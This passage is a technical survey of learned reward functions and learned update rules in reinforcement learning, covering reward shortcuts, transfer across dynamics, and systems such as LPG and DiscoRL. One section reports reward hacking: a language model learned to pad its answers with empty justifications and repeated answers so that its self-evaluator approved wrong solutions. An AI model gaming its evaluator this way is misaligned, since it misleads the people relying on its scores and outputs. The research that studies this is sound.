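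Averaging five networks solved the problem in this grid. Each network makes different errors in cells where it has little data, so the average has fewer false peaks. All the relearners then did at least as well as their samplers. The samplers' scores hardly changed, so those scores alone would not have shown the improvement.

Training the sampler for longer did not cause this harm in a smaller 10 × 10 grid, so the size of the problem depends on the environment. McKinney and colleagues warn that their remedies may not work at larger scale.

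### Do meta-learned rewards have the same weakness?

A preference-based reward is trained to predict a labeller's choices, while an outer loop selects a meta-learned reward for how well it trains a policy. This difference matters most when every lifetime starts with a new policy, because each lifetime then tests whether the reward can train a policy from scratch. A reward that cannot guide an untrained policy gets a low score. Zheng and colleagues trained their rewards this way, which helps explain why new learners could reuse them.

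LIRPG, MODAC and the capture-the-flag agents are closer to the half-cheetah experiment because their policies never restart. Their rewards may be even more likely to fail when used to train a new policy. The preference method keeps fitting its reward to old comparisons, but LIRPG updates its reward from recent episodes only, so nothing keeps that reward useful for an untrained policy. This is an inference from how the methods work, since none of these studies trained a new policy with the learned reward.

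False peaks can affect both kinds of method. An outer loop can remove a false peak that learners find during training, but not one in a place they never reach. Restarting the policy therefore protects against failures with new learners in familiar environments, but much less against failures in new environments. Pappalardo and colleagues found good transfer to new goal positions but a large drop on new task classes, which fits this pattern.

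### A reward that looked for the wrong thing

A learned reward can be correct throughout training and still depend on the wrong feature. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward directly from an expert policy's experience, which should be easier than learning from human judgements.

In the CoinFlipGoal environment, a goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner of a small grid. The agent earns 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. To calculate this reward properly, the network has to find the goal in the image before the move and check whether the agent covers it afterwards.

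The network had learned a shortcut of giving a reward of 1 when no goal was visible, which in training happened only when the agent was standing on the goal. Michaud and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel affected the network's output and found that the first image had little effect. They then tested the network on images they had edited by hand. It gave a reward close to 1 when they removed the goal, and close to 0 when they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of the two.

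Despite the shortcut, new policies did almost as well with the learned reward as with the true one in a new environment with goals in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the better outcome. Michaud and colleagues describe, but did not test, an environment in which the learned reward would fail. In it, touching some object removes every goal, and an agent trained with the learned reward would go to that object.

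The researchers found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward network relied on the score display. In Breakout, it relied on the ball because the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards, with and without the score on the screen.

| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
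|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Removing the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but policies trained on it earned 58% as much as policies trained on the true reward, up from 41% with the score present. Inspecting a learned reward can therefore reveal what it depends on, but finding out how much that dependence matters requires training a policy.

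### Two rewards that agree until a door closes

A reward that produces perfect behaviour in one environment may fail in another, because many rewards have the same best policy. In the earlier shaping example, with a discount factor of 0.9, going from A through B to the end state E was better than going straight to E.

Suppose an algorithm learns the shaped reward for that example but stores it as a fixed number for each action:

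| Action | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| At A, go to E | 1 | −0.8 |
| At A, go to B | 0 | 0 |
| At B, go to E | 2 | 0 |

Both rewards make the agent go through B. If the door between A and B is then locked, an agent that tries to go to B stays at A. Under the true reward, the agent should now go straight to E, but under the learned reward it loses nothing by pushing at the locked door and loses 0.8 by going to E, so it pushes at the door forever.

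Potential-based shaping would not cause this mistake if the agent calculated the shaping reward from the state it actually reached. Each failed attempt would then reduce the agent's reward by 0.18, for a total of 1.8 over an endless series of attempts, so the agent would prefer to lose 0.8. The learned reward fails because its values are correct only if the door is open.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that an unrestricted version of its method, AIRL, learns a reward that scores each action against the expert's best action in the original environment, so the reward largely encodes the expert's policy.

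Their remedy is to let the reward depend only on the current state. Shaping depends on where the agent goes next, so a reward that must give the same number for every action in a state usually cannot contain it. They prove that such a reward equals the true one, apart from an added constant, under three conditions:

- The true reward also depends only on the state.
- The learned reward reproduces the relative values of all the actions in the original environment, not just the best action.
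- The environment links all its states. Two states count as linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step, and links can form chains.

The learned reward then gives the right policy under any dynamics. Conversely, Fu and colleagues also prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that works under all dynamics must too.

In one experiment, a reward learned for a four-legged robot was used to train new policies after two of its legs were disabled. With the state-only reward, the new policies scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward and −58.8 for a policy copied from the original robot. Restricting the learned reward to states lowers performance when the true reward depends on actions. On the half-cheetah task, where the true reward penalizes effort, the state-only version scored 891.9 in an unchanged environment, compared with 1,839.8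 for the unrestricted version.

### Learning from several environments

The locked-door example violates the first condition, because the true reward at A depends on where the agent goes. Watching an expert behind the locked door would still expose the error, since the expert would go straight to E. Amin and Singh (2016) studied this idea in general in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that a learner that can choose any dynamics needs only a few experiments to recover the reward as fully as theoretically possible.

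Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two environments are enough. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight λ. If the expert's policy is π, the possible rewards are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where T gives the probability of each next state s′ and v can be any function of the state. An environment with n states therefore leaves n numbers undetermined. A second expert, with the same reward but different dynamics or a different discount factor, gives another formula with its own n unknowns. Both formulas must produce the same reward, which gives one equation for every state and action. The equations settle the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 random tests with 18 states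 and five actions, the rank was always the required 35.

Some rewards cannot be determined however many experts the learner watches. If the wind changes independently of what the agent does, a bonus for windy days does not affect anyone's behaviour, so no demonstration can reveal it. This matters little if the agent cannot control the wind in the new environment either. In a windy grid world, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the full reward, but the reward they learned from four experts was good enough to train an optimal policy under new wind patterns.

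The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition can mislead when the learner has only a limited number of demonstrations. In the paper's example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The condition holds, but the experts behave almost as they would if the reward had the opposite sign. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward leaves the rewarded state whenever it can.

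How well a learned reward transfers depends on how much the training environments differ, not only on whether they differ. A reward learned from two sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics, within a chosen margin of error, while a reward learned from a single environment is guaranteed to transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

The newest method, from Villin, Freihaut and colleagues' *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), first collects demonstrations in every available environment in turn. It then chooses the next environment as the one that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, but its guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

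The same reasoning suggests that an outer loop should vary the dynamics between lifetimes, so that rewards which encode one environment's best actions score badly. But these theorems apply to an agent that has already found the best policy for a reward. They don't guarantee that a learner will find that policy in a reasonable time, which is what many meta-learned rewards are mainly meant to help it do.

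### Rewards that suit only one learner

An outer loop selects rewards by how well particular learners perform with them, so a reward can become adapted to those learners' weaknesses. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the choice of learner matters by comparing 5,196 reward functions while varying the learning algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor. The experiments used a version of Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world in which Singh and colleagues had searched for rewards. Some rewards that worked well with one learner worked badly with another, and the rankings of the rewards were largely uncorrelated across learners.

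They also asked 30 experts to design a reward and choose a learner for this task, and 68% produced a reward overfitted to their choice of algorithm or settings. An outer loop that tests every candidate reward on one learner could easily overfit in the same way, although the experts' rewards were not meta-learned. Booth and colleagues suggest optimising the reward and the learner's settings together, but this would not make the reward work with other learners. The outer loop would have to test each reward on several learners to do that.

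The best reward also changes as a learner improves. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (2019) trains an agent to carry rubbish to a bin, and a meta-gradient adjusts the agent's practice reward according to how it does in the next match. The paper paused the agent's learning at match 1 and again at match 200, let the reward settle each time, and got two different rewards. By match 200, the agent could already deliver rubbish once per episode, so it needed to practise something else. A new learner that started with the second reward would miss what the first one teaches.

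A learned reward can also fail when the timing of events changes. In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward penalizes the agent before the usual time of a swap. If the swap came later or not at all, this penalty would only lower the agent's return.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a reward can suit one learner and not another. A language model trained by policy gradient learns slowly when the reward has low variance across the answers the model is likely to give. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 rank them in the same order as rewards of 1 and 0, but produce a policy gradient 50 times smaller.

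The variance depends on the model as well as the reward. If a reward distinguishes only between excellent answers, a model that never produces them gets almost no guidance. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, which of two rewards works better can depend on the starting policy. In their experiments with several language models and four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained.

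A model with 2.8 billion parameters learned more slowly from a reward built to rank every pair of answers correctly but give them similar scores than from rewards that ranked only about 59% to 66% of the model's own answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward raised the true score faster than the true reward did. But with longer training, the imperfect rewards stopped helping sooner, and some began to lower the true score.

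### When policies exploit the reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to some point and then reduces it. The paper also gives an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this decline.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) followed one such decline in a language model that solved school mathematics problems. The model's reward was higher when an evaluator assigned a higher probability to "yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator was the same model and had no access to the right answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the true answers.

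When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer many times. These additions led the evaluator to approve wrong solutions.

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judgements of four different language models. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Averaging did work in McKinney and colleagues' grid world, probably because the reward networks there made unrelated errors, which cancel out, while the four language models shared a tendency to agree with confident text.

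Showing the evaluator the true answers to some problems worked much better. Accuracy remained stable with answers to 10% of the problems and fell only slightly with 1%. The reward in this study came from a language model's judgement, not an outer loop, so these percentages may not apply to meta-learned rewards. The closest comparison is Ma and colleagues' reward agent, which taught the three-dimensional pickup task much better when it could keep learning from the extrinsic reward.

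## Learned rewards compared with learned policies and learning rules

An outer loop can use the same training tasks to learn a reward, a starting policy, a policy that adapts by itself, or a new learning algorithm. Learned algorithms have trained agents in environments very unlike the ones they were learned in, but most learned rewards have passed relearning tests only on closely related tasks. Much of this difference comes from what each component takes as input.

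### Where each component enters the learning process

A basic policy-gradient learner repeats the update

θ ← θ + α G ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

where G is the return that followed action a. A learned reward changes the numbers that add up to G, and a standard algorithm does the rest. The learned advantages in Pappalardo and colleagues' experiments replace G itself. A learned loss replaces the whole expression that the learner differentiates, so it sets the size and direction of every step. A complete update rule also determines what else the agent should predict, such as future returns, and how to use those predictions. MAML changes only the starting value of θ, and RL² replaces the update with changes in the network's memory.

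Zheng and colleagues point out that their method is a special case of RL², with the policy's weights as the memory and policy gradient as the rule for updating it. Splitting the system this way gives each part a clear role and makes it possible to replace the learner while keeping the reward.

An update rule can make large changes to a poor policy and smaller ones as the policy improves, which is harder to do with a reward. In the earlier two-action example, at θ = −4, the agent picks the better action, A, less than 2% of the time. With a reward of 1 for A and a step size of 1, policy gradient raises θ by only 0.018 on average. An update rule can instead set a target probability for A, say 0.9, and train the policy towards it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this raises θ by 0.9 − 0.018 = 0.88, about 50 times as much. A learned reward of 50 would have the same average effect at θ = −4,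 but at θ = 0 it would raise θ by 12.5, compared with 0.4 for the target. To avoid this, the reward would have to shrink as the policy improved, and the right schedule would depend on the learning algorithm.

| What the outer loop learns | What it can carry | What must stay the same on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (MAML) | Skills that a few updates can adapt | The policy network, observations and actions |
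| Recurrent policy (RL²) | Skills and a fast way of adapting them | The policy network, observations and actions |
| Reward computed from states | Which outcomes to seek and when to explore | The format and meaning of the states |
| Loss computed from states and actions | What to seek and how strongly to update | The format and meaning of states and actions |
| Update rule that does not receive states | How to learn from rewards and predictions | The outputs that the rule needs from the agent |

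*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) explains that meta-learning methods generally assume all tasks share one observation space and one time horizon, though rewards and dynamics may differ. It adds that this assumption is conventional rather than necessary. The update rules that transfer most widely do not rely on it.

### A loss that knows its environment

In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) learned a loss function for simulated robots. Their method, EPG, makes random changes to the loss network's parameters, trains new policies with each altered loss, and moves the parameters towards the changes that led to higher final returns. The loss network takes in recent states and actions and the policy's current output. It receives rewards only in tasks where the agent could not otherwise tell what to do.

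In every test, a new policy started from random weights. On tasks with varied body shapes, physics or targets, these policies learned faster than PPO agents, even when the learned loss received no reward and PPO did. The loss had encoded the goal of the task, much as a learned reward can.

In the hardest test, a four-legged robot had to reach goals to the left after meta-training only with goals to the right. With RL² the robot still walked right, though more slowly. MAML's policy also went the wrong way after one update. After ten updates of 8,192 steps each, MAML's policy did better than RL², but it learned far more slowly than policies trained with EPG's loss, which quickly reached the new goals. EPG's loss received the goal's position as an input, so it did not have to help the robot find the goal.

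On a one-legged hopper, Houthooft and colleagues learned a loss from lifetimes of 128 policy updates, then used it for 1,536. Performance declined and eventually collapsed once training went past 128 updates. Starting some of the meta-training lifetimes from partly trained policies fixed this. Policies with more or fewer layers or units than the original still learned to walk, but not as well.

All these tests kept the same kind of robot and the same observations, so *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* describes EPG as effective only for a small family of tasks at a time.

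### Removing the states

*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduces MetaGenRL, whose learned objective takes rewards, actions, the time step and value estimates from an ordinary critic as inputs, but not states. The objective averages over the components of an action, so it works for robots with different numbers of joints. The objective network has about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for each agent's policy and critic, and its small size limits how much it can memorise about any one environment.

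MetaGenRL improves the objective by updating a policy with it, then using the critic to estimate whether the new policy's actions are better. Differentiating through both steps gives a meta-gradient without training a policy to completion. Twenty agents collected 12 million steps in total. The researchers then froze the objective and trained new agents for a million steps each. The table shows returns in environments not used in meta-training.

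| Method | Hopper, after half-cheetah and moon landing | Moon landing, after half-cheetah and hopper |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 2,363 | 18 |
| EPG | 8 | −540 |
| RL² | 5 | −479 |
| PPO, no meta-training | 1,894 | 187 |
| DDPG/TD3, no meta-training | 2,718 | 288 |

MetaGenRL's objective beat PPO on the hopper but did much worse than PPO on moon landing. Adding two more walking robots to the meta-training set lowered the moon-landing return further, to −148. An objective learned only from walking robots may therefore work best on walking robots.

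RL² reached 283 on moon landing when that task was in its training set, so its poor result in the table is a failure to generalise. EPG's low scores have a different cause, since it also did badly on its training environments, even after a billion steps. The settings in *Evolved Policy Gradients* imply about 10 billion steps for the hopper alone.

### From toy worlds to Atari

MetaGenRL still needs a critic trained in the standard way. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) removes this requirement with a method called LPG. The agent outputs action probabilities and a vector of 30 numbers with no fixed meaning. For each step, the update rule receives the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the chosen action, and the vectors before and after the step. It never receives the observation or which action was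 chosen. Its outputs specify how much more or less likely the action should become and what the vector should have been.

The outer loop therefore has to learn a use for the vector, and the one it learned was similar to a value function. In grid worlds, some of the vector's 30 numbers were large near rewards, and these large numbers spread to neighbouring cells. A small network could recover the true values from the vector almost as accurately as from standard value estimates, and could also recover values for shorter horizons.

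The researchers trained LPG's update rule on 15 toy environments, which were grid worlds and simple chains of states where the first action determines a reward at the end. New agents then used the frozen rule to learn 57 Atari games and exceeded human scores on 14. The rule performed worse than A2C overall but better on some games. The researchers had used two of the Atari games to choose the best rule and its settings, and had added a baseline to the update that improved Atari results slightly, so the test was not entirely independent of Atari.

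Transfer improved quickly as the number of toy environments grew, and the chains with delayed rewards helped a lot. Oh and colleagues found that clearing the rule's memory at the end of each episode improved generalisation, because it made environment-specific patterns harder to exploit. The reward network in Random ABC, by contrast, needs to keep its memory between episodes to record what object A is worth.

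### DiscoRL

*disco rl*, the project page for the *Nature* paper "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes DiscoRL, a much larger successor. Its rule also works from rewards and the agent's own predictions, some of which have no predefined meaning. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, shares the rule, and meta-gradients improve it.

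The researchers produced two versions. Disco57 came from 57 Atari games. Disco103 came from those games plus ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (first-person 3D tasks). They froze both versions and used them to train agents in Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game), and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes).

| Rule | Meta-training environments | Held-out environments | Meta-training cost |
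|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 15 toy environments | 57 Atari games | About 10 billion steps; 16 TPUv2 cores for 24 hours |
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | About 34 billion steps |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |

Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. It also worked for agents that had many more parameters and used much more data than those in meta-training, and it improved with more numerous and varied training environments. Meta-training Disco103 took about 123,000 core-hours on a newer generation of chip, 320 times as many as LPG took.

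An outside test gives a more mixed picture for small agents. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used the frozen Disco103 rule to train small networks for 4 million steps on six tasks, and compared it with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from the Q-learning family. The Atari agents received the game's memory contents instead of images. Gaspard also trained a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. These are mean returns over five agents:

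| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Moon landing | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse than DQN on four tasks and better on two. The four Atari games were among its training games, so the test changed the inputs, the network and the length of training for these, but not the game. Disco103 learned from agents with lifetimes of at least 20 million steps, so a budget of 4 million may be too short to show its strengths.

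After about 225 million steps of meta-training, GREMLIN performed worse than DQN but better than its own untrained version on all six tasks. Some knowledge of how to learn therefore transferred from random networks to real games, although the evidence comes from only one meta-training run.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in cooperative tasks where a partner was learning too. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103 did worse in a short navigation task. The team's return rose by 1.07, but the partner's learning hid a decline in the Disco103 agent. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12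 lower than before training.

### Why rules have crossed wider gaps

Every reinforcement learning environment has rewards, and every agent can make predictions about them. A learning rule that uses only rewards and predictions can transfer unchanged from a grid world to Seaquest. The agent's own network handles the differences between environments by learning to turn screens into predictions.

A learned reward usually depends directly on the states. One of the 39 numbers in a Meta-World observation measures how far the gripper is open. The number in the same position for another robot might be the angle of a knee, so a reward trained on the first robot would be meaningless on the second. The states in Gaspard's artificial games are arbitrary lists of 32 numbers, so nothing learned about particular states there could apply to Atari.

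The choice of inputs seems to matter more for transfer than whether the outer loop produces a reward or a rule. EPG learned a loss tied to states and was tested only within narrow families of tasks. Alet and colleagues' curiosity programs produce rewards, but they adapt to their inputs and transferred from a grid room to simulated walking robots.

The rewards in these studies were also trained on fewer and less varied tasks than Disco103, so they have had less chance to generalise. Disco103 learned from 103 environments, while Pappalardo and colleagues trained a reward on ten classes of task and Zheng and colleagues trained each of theirs on a single kind of grid world.

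A learning rule without access to states applies more widely, but it cannot store the fact that a key opens a box, which the learned reward in Key-Box did store.

Goldie and colleagues found a similar trade-off among learning algorithms. In one experiment, they replaced the part of PPO that discourages large policy changes. A version written by a language model did worst in the training environments but best in new ones, probably because it stayed close to ordinary PPO. Neural network versions did better in training but transferred less well. The language model's versions needed some tuning in each new environment, though.

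### What rewards still offer

A designer can add a learned reward to an existing system without rebuilding the agent, but a learned rule requires more of the agent. In Gaspard's experiments, the agents had to output a 600-number prediction, which the rule trained. MetaGenRL's objective made no meaningful progress without value estimates.

Learned rewards also make it easier to replace the learner. Zheng and colleagues kept the learned reward when they switched from actor-critic learning to Q-learning. DiscoRL has no direct equivalent, because the rule it learns is itself the learning algorithm. That rule can train different networks, but replacing it with Q-learning would discard what the outer loop learned. The advantage of rewards is limited in practice, because there is evidence that a reward can suit one learner and not another.

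A standard algorithm also keeps whatever guarantees it has for a fixed reward. LPG has no such guarantees, so its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. In grid worlds, however, Oh and colleagues found that predictions from two different starting points converged to almost the same values.

Some rewards are easy to inspect. Singh and colleagues could see the penalty for thirst in a table of four numbers, and a programmer can check a reward written by a language model line by line. A large reward network is harder to understand, but researchers can at least plot its output, as Zheng and colleagues did for Random ABC. Goldie and colleagues rate learning algorithms stored in neural networks as poorly interpretable and those written by language models as highly interpretable, so interpretability depends on whether a component is a network or code as well as on its role.

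Recent comparisons give little direct evidence on whether a learned reward or a learned update rule makes better use of the same experience. Goldie and colleagues compared ways of learning update rules, optimisers and parts of PPO, but did not include learned rewards. Gaspard compared learned rules with DQN, and Luo and Li compared Disco103 with MAPPO and a learned optimiser. A direct test could meta-train a reward and an update rule on the same Meta-World classes for the same number of steps, then use each to train new policies on other classes. Repeating the test with the entries of each observation reordered would show how much of the reward's benefit depends on each entry having a fixed meaning.
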